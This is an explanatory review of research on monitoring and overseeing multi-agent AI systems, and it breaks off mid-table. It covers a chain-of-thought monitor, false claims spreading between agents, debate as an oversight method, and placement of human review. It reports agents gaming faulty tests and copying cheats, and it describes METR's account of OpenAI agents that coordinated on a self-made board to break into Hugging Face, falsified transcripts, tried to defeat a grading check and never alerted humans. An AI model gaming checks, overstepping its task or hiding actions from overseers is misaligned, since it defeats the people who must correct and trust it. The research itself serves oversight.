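A system of agents can go wrong in many ways, but most monitors are designed to detect only one. In *OwlSight*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small monitor, based on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, that takes a written description of the behaviour to detect. The description can be narrow, such as whether a particular expert's opinion moved the model towards answer B, or broad, such as whether the model gives in to outside pressure. For long chains of thought, the monitor scores overlapping sections and averages the two highest scores, so that a brief warning sign isn't missed.

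The team tested it on 15,971 chains of thought and 11 categories of behaviour. The score was

100 × share of real cases flagged × share of other cases cleared.

A monitor that flags 80% of real cases and clears 90% of the others scores 72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags cases by coin toss scores about 25.

| Target | OwlSight, narrow description | OwlSight, broad description |
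|---|---|---|
| Getting round safety rules (jailbreaks) | 93.0 | not given here |
| Hallucination | 89.1 | 82.8 |
| Sabotage | 85.5 | 66.1 |
| Deception | 48.7 | 46.1 |
| Reward hacking | 18.0 | 40.9 |
| Average of all 11 | 69.6 | 66.8 |

Qwen3.8-Flash, the strongest general-purpose model in the comparison, came close to OwlSight with narrow descriptions, averaging 68.3, but fell to 55.1 with broad ones. OwlSight therefore has an advantage mainly when a supervisor can't specify in advance exactly what to look for.

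Its weakest result was on reward hacking, which agents in shared research projects have done repeatedly. With a narrow description, it scored below chance. This may be partly because Yan and colleagues used the same flagging threshold for all 11 categories, and a monitor that rarely flags a behaviour can score badly even if its few flags are right. Other models did better here, but none scored above 44 with a narrow description or 58 with a broad one.

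The scores also depend on how the researchers decided whether a behaviour had occurred. When the final output didn't settle this, they labelled the case by reading the chain of thought. A behaviour that left no trace in the text could then be labelled absent, so for those cases the test can't measure how much a monitor would miss when a model doesn't write down what it is doing.

Models sometimes reveal misconduct in their written reasoning. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's own analysis indicated that a monitor reading the agents' chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

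## How errors and cheating spread between agents

When one agent makes a mistake, others may repeat it until several of them seem to have confirmed it, even if none of them is dishonest. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how this happens when agents build on what another agent wrote, treat repetition as support, and store unchecked claims that they later reuse.

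Suppose one agent misreads a supplier's website and notes the price of a part as £40 instead of £400. A second agent uses the note to write a budget, and a third summarises the budget. An agent that later looks up the price finds three documents with the same wrong price. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) calls this false corroboration and proposes counting documents as independent evidence only if they trace back to entirely separate original sources, so the note, budget and summary would count as one piece of evidence.

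Showing a judge the original material may not stop errors from spreading. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that read the same feed accepted rumours more than half the time, both when they voted and when a judge with access to the original material decided. Reports that explain a conclusion differently can still rely on the same unverified link between two facts. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tested rules for what agents may add to a shared memory. Falsehoods got in whether the rule relied on agreement, consistency or the authority of the source.

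### How a false claim takes hold

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a single false claim in teams of agents and tracked how many came to rely on it. In their model, an agent has a chance β of adopting the claim from each agent it reads that already relies on it. An agent that has adopted the claim drops it with probability δ in each round. If every agent reads d others, the claim spreads at first when

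βd > δ.

In a team with no central agent, the best fit to the data was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. At these values, the claim would spread even if each agent read only one other, and by the end about 98% of the agents relied on it. With a central agent, δ was zero and the claim reached the whole team. Since δ covers every way an agent might recover, including checking the facts, these teams almost never corrected the claim unaided. Software that traced claims to their origin and intervened when needed kept the false claim out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

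### Early and late checks

An outside check can correct a wrong entry, but agents may overwrite the correction if most of the other entries are still wrong. Gupta (2026), in *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus*, studied this with a shared record of 16 entries about one fact, 14 of them wrong:

1. In an ordinary update, an agent reads three entries chosen at random and overwrites a random entry with the value that most of the three give.
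2. In a check, a program looks up the true value and writes it into a random entry.
3. The record goes through 128 updates, 12 of which are checks.

If a share x of the entries are wrong, an ordinary update writes a wrong value with probability 3x² − 2x³, the formula for a majority of three independent voters. At the start, this is about 96%. Once fewer than half the entries are wrong, ordinary updates tend to spread the right value instead. The table shows the share of entries still wrong at the end:

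| When the 12 checks took place | Exact calculation | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 29.8% | 33.7% | 51.4% |
| Spread evenly | 69.2% | 59.7% | 42.4% |
| All at the end | 45.8% | 45.5% | 30.6% |

In the calculation, 12 early checks leave an average of about 6.5 wrong entries, few enough that ordinary updates usually correct the rest. Evenly spread checks do worst because the agents undo each correction before the next one arrives. In a large record, checks made at a steady rate would have to be more than 11% of updates to overturn a wrong majority, and here they were only 9%.

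Late checks appear more effective than they are because their results are measured before the agents can overwrite the corrections. With GPT-4.1 mini, early checks produced an entirely correct record in 11 of 18 trials and an entirely wrong one in 6. Late checks never produced an entirely correct record.

The tests with language models did not show that any schedule was better, since all four differences were within the margin of error. When two of the three entries were wrong, mini wrote the wrong value in 95 of 96 cases and nano in 60. Early checks matter most when agents follow the majority closely, as mini did.

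Twelve checks may also be too few. Nine bring the average number of wrong entries just below half, but the record then recovers only 52% of the time. A 95% chance of recovery takes 23 checks, partly because random checks often land on entries that are already right. Checking each entry once would fix the record in 16 checks. A system that can write the true value into every entry needs only one lookup, so a designer who can correct every copy of a claim at once has little need for a schedule.

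### Cheating after seeing a teammate cheat

Agents can also copy each other's rule-breaking. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments, with designs and predictions fixed in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. About four in five agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

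Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Agents were told not to tamper with the tests or tailor their code to them, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An honest agent could either report the faulty test or submit a correct program that failed it.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 or 16, agents could open a file with the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Automatic labels showed whether each program had been accepted, and passing the visible tests was the only requirement. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

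Even in the first round, when the file was empty and there was nothing to copy, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions stating that the system would accept any program that passed the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty file and were not given the sentence.

### Permission or method

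An accepted cheat shows an agent a method that works and suggests that using it is allowed. Vaid tried to separate the two effects. The sentence about acceptance, which offered permission but no method, greatly increased cheating. Showing lone agents a working cheat as an anonymous piece of code, with no suggestion that it was allowed, raised the number that cheated from 4 to 12 out of 60.

Other experiments kept the cheat the same and changed its description in the file. Agents copied it far more often when it was labeled "accepted" than when it was labeled "rejected" or had no label. Adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%.

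Permission therefore matters, but most agents still copied the cheat after permission had been withdrawn, probably because every honest program had failed and the cheat was the only working code they could see. Telling lone agents that the anonymous code came from a teammate whose work had been accepted did not make them copy it more often, which fits the permission explanation poorly.

Agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. That reasoning may not reflect what caused their choice, so Vaid gives more weight to the experiments with labels.

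In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each program instead of relying on the tests. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected ones stayed in the file with their labels, and of the 172 agents that then saw one, 59 cheated. Even a reviewer that rejects almost every cheat can therefore leave them where other agents may copy them. Removing rejected work from the file might help, but Vaid did not test this.

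The habit could also carry over to new work. When agents were given a second problem with an empty file in the same conversation, 70% cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if their first file had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Starting a new session may therefore remove much of the effect.

### Networks and warnings

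Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far one cheat could spread. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest work. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

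None of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the spread depended heavily on the task. Seeing honest work fail could also encourage cheating. In a separate test, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none did when the file was empty.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. When the planted honest agents told others that the test was faulty, 12% of the network cheated after three rounds, compared with 30% without the warnings. In smaller teams with one cheater and unlabeled cheats, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two.

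Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted the cheat. In one comparison, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning about an accepted cheat, but only 20% did after the same warning about an unlabelled one. A note that an honest agent left above its own code in the file had almost no effect on whether agents copied an accepted cheat. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes tests the agents can't see, and giving warnings before the code is accepted.

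### Which models copy cheats

The models varied widely. This table shows the percentage of agents that cheated, depending on how many accepted cheats they saw:

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

Luna's cheating rate of 44% is far above its 7% rate when working alone, probably because the team instructions included the sentence about acceptance. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model tested, never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it was shown an accepted cheat.

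Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found a different order. They trained small open models until the models cheated, then gave other models examples of their code from different tasks. Given ten examples, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated 84.9% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 76.5%, Claude Opus 5 17.4% and GPT-5.5 0.4%.

The two studies tested different versions of the models and different kinds of cheat, so they don't contradict each other. Within the second study, the order also depended on how the researchers counted. When GPT-5.5 failed at first and could try again after seeing the test results, it cheated in about 25% of cases. Counting only first attempts would have missed this. A cheat that looked like ordinary testing code generally spread more easily than one that seemed unrelated to the task.

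Hu and colleagues also derived a condition for cheating to spread from one agent to the next. While cheats are still rare, each step multiplies their share of the passing programs by

R = kθ/u,

where k is the number of examples an agent reads, θ is the chance that it cheats when exactly one of them is a cheat, and u is the chance that it solves the task when none is. Suppose an agent reads five examples and θ is 10%. If it solves 40% of tasks, R is 1.25 and cheating grows. If it solves 80%, R is about 0.63 and cheating dies out, because honest solutions crowd out the cheats. Vaid's task is an extreme case, since no honest program could pass.

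On hard tasks, cheating sometimes persisted after the original cheat had left the chain. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, comments justifying the cheat appeared in the code and became more persuasive along the chain. When another model, Qwen3-235B, received five examples of the original code and could retry failed tasks, it cheated on 16% of them. With code from the sixth step of the chain, it cheated on 83%.

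Separate reviewing agents blocked most of the cheats, though they also rejected some genuine solutions. Most of the reviewers let more cheats through when they were told that the code had passed the automatic tests. A reviewer may therefore be more reliable if it isn't told the test result.

### The July 2026 message board

The agents in these experiments shared files because the researchers had set them up to do so. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI built their own channel and used it to organise the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what they did, mainly between 7 and 13 July. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

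OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. Each had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The test's creators estimated that 30% to 40% of the programs could not be broken into that way. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but some with impossible tasks discovered that they could leave messages in an internal service they shared. The first post on the main message board was a request for help, and within three hours 53 agents were posting there.

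About 1,200 agents eventually used the board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. They soon worked out how to produce the required data without doing the task, which would have earned them full marks. But they had read the test's published description and believed that a second check would examine their transcripts and disqualify them. They spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI was not running.

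### How the agents divided the work

One agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. The agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Separate groups tried to alter the target programs, the transcripts and the grading. The coordinator also appointed recruiters, who persuaded agents near the end of their budgets to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the others information.

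The agents developed rules for working together. They named owners for shared resources, asked each other to hold off, and let others veto plans. After one agent posted under another's name by mistake, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. But the rules did not always work. One agent announced a risky plan and allowed about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead.

The attack grew out of the effort to learn how the test was graded. On 11 July, one agent found a way to obtain data from Hugging Face's servers, and another repeated it and posted the method. The share of agents on the board taking part then rose from about 20% to over 90%. In all, about 700 agents joined.

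This resembles Vaid's experiments, in which agents copied a method after seeing it work. But the agents on the board also had a common goal and received direct requests. One OpenAI researcher noted that they had been trained to collaborate in some situations, so imitation alone can't explain the spread.

### Objections that stayed on the board

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely changed what they did. One reasoned that the attack was out of scope but continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it."

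One agent, however, concluded that the activity was malicious and refused to take part. Another asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset. An agent that had probably joined the attack itself vetoed this as an attempt to manipulate a person, and the agent that had asked dropped the idea.

A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did. Some decided it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one. Some instead took their concerns to the board, which they treated as the authority. Vaid cites a similar case studied by Paglieri and colleagues, in which agents reported a cheat to the group but had no means of stopping it. When a warning reaches only other agents, it has an effect only if one of them is willing and able to act.

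### Using AI to investigate AI

METR's team had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought. In about 7% of them, agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions. All the cases found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but more careful falsification would have been harder to detect. In the cases examined, the agents that wrote about altering transcripts wanted to fool the automatic grader, not people. They showed little interest in disguising their chains of thought, which made their motives easier to reconstruct.

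Most of the transcripts were too long for people to read in full, often millions of tokens each. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. The agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis. To test whether the collection was complete, an analysis agent tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their senders. It found the exact action behind 93 of them and the likely sender of six more. The investigators concluded that they had collected over 90% of the activity on the board.

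The analysis itself inspired less confidence. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit harmful code under an innocent description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.

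The investigators checked what they could by hand but often had to accept the AI's account. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so some of the agents under investigation were the same model as the one analyzing them. METR reported no sign that the model had lied in its analysis but was not confident the team would have noticed a lie.

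## How well people judge between arguing AIs

METR's investigators had to decide how far to trust an AI's account of the evidence, with no second model arguing against it. Adversarial debate supplies that second model, and several teams have tested how much it helps. The most recent experiments with people follow the same pattern:

1. A person sees two opposing statements, says which is true, and gives a confidence rating from 0 to 100.
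2. Two models argue over several rounds, one for each statement.
3. The person chooses again.

A comparison group goes through consultancy and can question the single model, which argues for the true statement about half the time.

### What the judge could not see

Results from 2022 to 2024 depended heavily on whether the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Michael and colleagues (2023) gave debaters a source text that the judge could not see, and judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used the same arrangement with science-fiction stories. Debate between stronger models helped weaker models judge correctly, and people judged better than models under every procedure tested.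 Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested tasks in which nothing was hidden from the judge, and debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer directly.

When debaters can read a text that the judge cannot, debate looks useful partly because they can supply facts that settle the question. A supervisor who already has all the material instead needs help seeing what it implies.

### A test on unfamiliar science

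*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, collected 507 judgments from people recruited online, who agreed not to look anything up. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and no text was hidden from the judges.

The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments, including exoplanets, nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. People first chose between a true and a false general statement, for example that humans have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. About half chose the false one. They then chose between two specific statements. For aircraft, one was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The other was that it paid for exploratory research and later gave up because the idea wasn't viable. Someone who thinks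 supersonic airliners never existed will tend to pick the second.

Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. In this case, one debater pointed out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. The other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A reader who remembers Concorde can settle this at once, but anyone else has to decide which debater to believe.

The table shows the percentage of people who chose the right specific statement, and their average confidence:

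| What people read | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 | 57.4 | 73.4 |
| Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 | 58.2 | 67.9 |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6 | 58.4 | 53.1 | 57.1 |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 52.0 | 63.0 | 56.3 | 65.8 |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 50.5 | 54.3 | 63.5 | 71.1 |

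The main result, the rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, comes from 92 people. Nineteen of them switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. Among the 80 people in the consultancy group, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Consultancy also raised people's confidence the most, even though their answers did not improve overall.

The final accuracy of 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and 92 people guessing at random would do at least as well about 9% of the time. The group started well below 50%, so about half of its improvement only brought it up to the level of guessing. With groups this small, its final nine-point lead over consultancy could also be due to chance.

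The other groups strengthen the case for debate. People in the last two rows of the table gave their second answer before any discussion, so up to that point they had done the same thing as the main group. Across all three groups (324 people), accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. Debate therefore seems to help people, but they were still wrong about four times in ten.

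In the main group, people who started with the false general belief improved the most, from 20.0% to 44.4%, but still scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Those who started with the true belief rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. The researchers also suggest that what people learned carried over to related questions, because the group that answered a different question finished at 58.4%. The evidence for this is weak, since that figure was not significantly above 50%.

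People's judgments were more often correct when they were confident. In a combined sample, 61.3% of all judgments were correct, compared with 75.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 85. These high-confidence judgments made up only 28% of the total.

The questions were simpler than most work that needs oversight, since people had to assess facts rather than follow a long chain of reasoning. No subject expert checked the statements, and at least one is debatable. The statement that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs" is marked as true, but that depends on what counts as an organ.

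### How good the single adviser is

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested people on COVID-19, a subject where many already had firm opinions. Thirty-four people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics judged claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite reference sources. Participants could question the models in both debate and consultancy.

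Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points both for people with mainstream views and for sceptics. Consultancy lowered the mainstream group's accuracy from 63.4% to about 56% and raised the sceptics' from 59.3% to 64.3%.

The consultancy average combines two very different situations. From the session counts that Rahman and colleagues report, people ended with the right answer 84% of the time when the consultant argued for it, and 37% of the time when the consultant argued against it. They were mostly following the consultant. If a consultant is right with probability q, and people follow it to the same extent, their expected accuracy is about

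37.4% + 46.5% × q.

People would be as accurate with a consultant as they were with debate (70.1%) if the consultant were right about 70% of the time, and more accurate if it were right more often. Elasky and colleagues also note that earlier results tended to favour debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

Commercial models are right far more than 70% of the time on many questions, so consultancy, which uses a single adviser, might do better than debate on average in everyday use. But people need oversight most when the model is wrong, and consultancy did badly in those cases. Only 49% of people who started with the right answer kept it when the consultant argued against it. Such losses were less common in debate. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

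The experiment also used the Brier score to compare how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. The score is the average squared difference between a person's confidence, as a fraction, and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. People scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so their confidence was only slightly more useful than a constant 50% after debate and was misleading after consultancy.

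### Models as judges

If models could judge debates as well as people, developers could run many more of them. The 2026 experiment gave its debates to eight models as well. The table shows the percentage of right answers when the researchers had not told the models what to believe:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
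| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4 | 62.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2 | 58.6 |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Claude did no better with consultancy, where its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6%.

The three small models lost accuracy partly because they favoured whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first, and 42.4% when it came second. Showing each debate in both orders reveals this bias. The order did not significantly affect Claude Sonnet 4.

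Most of these facts were probably in the larger models' training data, so debate could add little. Even after losing six points, Claude was right far more often than the people. The paper's title is about whether judges correct their mistakes, but a judge that makes few mistakes has few chances to do so.

To create more mistakes, the researchers instructed models to hold the false general belief, so that they could compare them with the people who had started with it. Debate raised those people's accuracy from 20.0% to 44.4%. It also raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% and GPT-4o's from 17.7% to 26.8%. However, it pushed Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 further towards the false belief, lowering their accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% and from 16.7% to 5.6%, respectively.

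It is hard to tell whether those models were unpersuaded or were following instructions. They were instructed to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to change it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept to the false answer may just have given more weight to the first instruction.

### Why the two studies disagree about models

Rahman and colleagues were much more positive about model judges. Models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and views on COVID-19 were right 78.5% of the time after debate, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for models without such a persona. The researchers see models with personas as possible supervisors for advanced AI.

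The studies disagree partly because they compare different things. The 78.5% is a final score, and the larger models in the 2026 study also had higher final scores than people, as long as nobody had given them a false belief. The 2026 study's negative conclusion is about the change in scores from before the debate to after it. A model can have a higher final score than a person because it knew more at the start, even if it learned nothing from the debate.

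The debaters also had different information to offer the judges. The COVID-19 debaters could cite sources, which may have given a model new evidence. The 2026 debaters had no special access to the answers, and mostly argued about facts that the larger models had already learned. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* suggests that debate helps most when it supplies missing information, and less when it has to overturn an existing belief.

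A third difference is how the researchers gave the models their beliefs. The COVID-19 personas still let the models use what they had learned in training. The 2026 instructions overrode that training so strongly that most models told to hold a false belief got under 20% of their answers right at the start. The two studies also used different questions and models, so no single explanation is certain.

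The strength of the judge relative to the debaters may also matter. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. In the 2026 study, the small models were much weaker than the debaters, and Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in strength to Claude Opus 4.5. People don't fit this pattern well, because they still improved even though they were probably the furthest behind the debaters in knowledge.

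### Juries of people

A designer who can't find one reliable judge might use several. The 2026 researchers tested this after the experiment by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The members never met. The groups' majority votes were correct 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

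In a confidence-weighted vote, each person's vote counts in proportion to their stated confidence. If two people choose one statement with confidence 30 each and a third chooses the other with confidence 80, the third person's choice wins 80 to 60. The UK AI Security Institute has asked whether weighting people's ratings this way would improve the training of AI systems. Here, confidence weighting did slightly better than a plain majority, but the difference after the debate was only two groups out of 72.

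The plain vote did about as well as theory predicts. The 324 people combined earlier were right 58.6% of the time, and a majority of three independent people with that accuracy would be right 62.8% of the time. The people may therefore have made fairly independent mistakes, unlike the models in many AI panels.

Discussion made people more confident without clearly making them more accurate. In one condition, people who had read the debate discussed it in online chat rooms of two to four for up to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1. When people instead talked with two AI models that argued opposite sides, their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was within the noise, and their confidence rose by five points.

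### Panels of models

The researchers also formed panels of three or seven model judges and told some to hold the true general belief and others the false one. The majority was always as narrow as possible, two to one or four to three. After reading the debate, the judges exchanged arguments and could change their answers. The table shows how often judges in the minority did so:

| Panel | Right minority gave way | Wrong minority gave way |
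|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels, judges changed right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to right ones. The gap for three copies could be due to chance, but the contrast between uniform and mixed panels of seven is much clearer. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in the mixed panels of seven and lowered it from 50.9% to 48.1% in the uniform ones. The judges in mixed panels also had different demographic personas, so the benefit may not come from the mix of models alone.

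Requiring three copies of Claude to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Some of that loss came from scoring, because the researchers counted as wrong the 4% of panels that never agreed. But accuracy fell by over ten points in panels where most judges held the true belief, and none of those panels gained a right answer through discussion.

These findings are evidence against the idea that a true argument naturally wins among copies of one model. The evidence is not conclusive, because the judges were told what to believe and may have followed false instructions more firmly than true ones. Telling judges to believe something false also made them less confident when they answered correctly than when they answered wrongly, so a confidence-weighted vote among them would give extra weight to their errors.

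### When most judges make the same mistake

Juries of people have the same limit as panels of models, because extra members don't correct a mistake that most of them share. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, writes the human judge as

H: X → ΔY,

where X is the set of questions and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over answers. For any question, H therefore gives the chance of each answer that a person might return. M is the procedure around the judge, including when it consults a person and whether a debater may reply. The requirement is that M(H), the procedure with its human judge, be safe. If H is only noisy, M can ask enough people to see through the noise. If H is systematically wrong, asking more people confirms the error.

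In the 2026 experiment, people who began with the false general belief were right 44.4% of the time after the debate. If 101 such people each had that chance of being right on every question and voted independently, their majority vote would be right only about 13% of the time.

A dishonest debater can make judges less accurate by looking for claims that people tend to get wrong. Suppose most people are mistaken about only 1% of the claims that could decide a debate. If the debater can choose among 200 unrelated claims, the chance that most people are wrong about at least one of them is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A judge who is right on 99% of ordinary questions could therefore misjudge most debates in which the dishonest debater knows which claims to choose.

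In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) showed that when debates break a claim into smaller ones, systematic errors by judges could allow dishonest debaters to win, much as DeepMind's solver learned to exploit its judge in training. They argued on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury could reduce this risk, because a trick that works on one juror may fail on another. They also predicted that a larger jury would not help if its members shared a bias. Increasing the uniform panels of models from three judges to seven brought no reliable gain, which fits that prediction.

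The human results show how people cope with an average false claim. Voudouris and colleagues consider it crucial to know how people cope with the worst one a debater could find, but the experiment did not test this. Each debater had a fixed statement to defend and did not know what the judge believed, so it could not search for a claim the judge was likely to get wrong.

A jury also addresses only some of the weaknesses of human judges. *AI alignment is a human problem*, a companion paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists five: biased judgement, contested values, limited attention, limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and lack of expertise. Jurors with different biases may correct one another, but if none of them understands the subject, they still have to rely on the debaters.

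### Debaters that believe what they argue

Debate is supposed to favour the truth because lying is harder than refuting a lie. But a debater that believes a false statement can defend it without lying. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) used moral dilemmas and other questions with no agreed answer to test whether a debater's own view matters.

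One study asked four models each question five times and took each model's most common reply as its belief. It then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its position, which left 145 of the original 300. The models debated these before a weaker judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed.

When another model compared arguments that the same AI debater had written for opposite sides of a question, it rated those against the debater's belief as higher in quality, particularly for clarity and relevance. A judge who rewards these qualities may therefore favour the side the debater rejects. When the debaters could choose a position, they also tended to pick the one the judge seemed likely to hold, even if they believed otherwise.

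All the judges in that experiment were models, so the effect on people is unknown. If it carries over, it favors the true answer only when the debaters know which answer is true. Claude Opus 4.5 probably knew most of the facts in the 2026 experiment, which would have given the debater defending the true statement an advantage. People might do worse on questions where both debaters believe the same falsehood, because the debater defending it would be more persuasive.

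## Where human review sits in a system of many agents

Each person in the debate experiments judged one question at a time, but agents in a working system may take thousands of actions a day. A designer therefore has to decide which actions a person sees and when. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which still relied mainly on human evaluation.

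A person can hold four positions in such a system, and a designer can combine them:

| Position | What the person sees | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | One proposed action, before it happens | Attention for every action, while the agent waits | Harm that builds up over several harmless-looking actions |
| Deciding escalated cases | Cases that a checker has flagged | Time for every flag, including false alarms | Errors that no checker flags |
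| Auditing samples afterwards | Finished work and its logs | Time in proportion to the sample | Most individual errors, and the chance to prevent them |
| Setting rules, tests and limits | The system's design and overall results | Skilled work before launch and after every change | Situations that nobody foresaw |

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves an agent's overall plan can't catch a wrong detail in a later command. If the agent asks for approval only after taking an irreversible action, the person learns about the action but has no control over it.

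In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to describe three oversight practices: auditing afterwards, monitoring in real time and steering. According to a summary by the Social Science Research Council, they concluded that overseers need to know what the system can do, see enough of what it is doing, have real control over it, and step in on time. An auditor may see the whole job but only when it is too late to change it, while someone who approves single actions can step in on time but sees little of the rest.

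### Approving every action

Approving each action appears to give people the most control over an agent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this approach with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

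People in the first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model let eight actions through and asked the person about the other ten, including all seven that overstepped. People in the third group set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

| Arrangement | Average number of requests | Average time spent | Overstepping actions blocked |
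|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves everything | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 59.6% |
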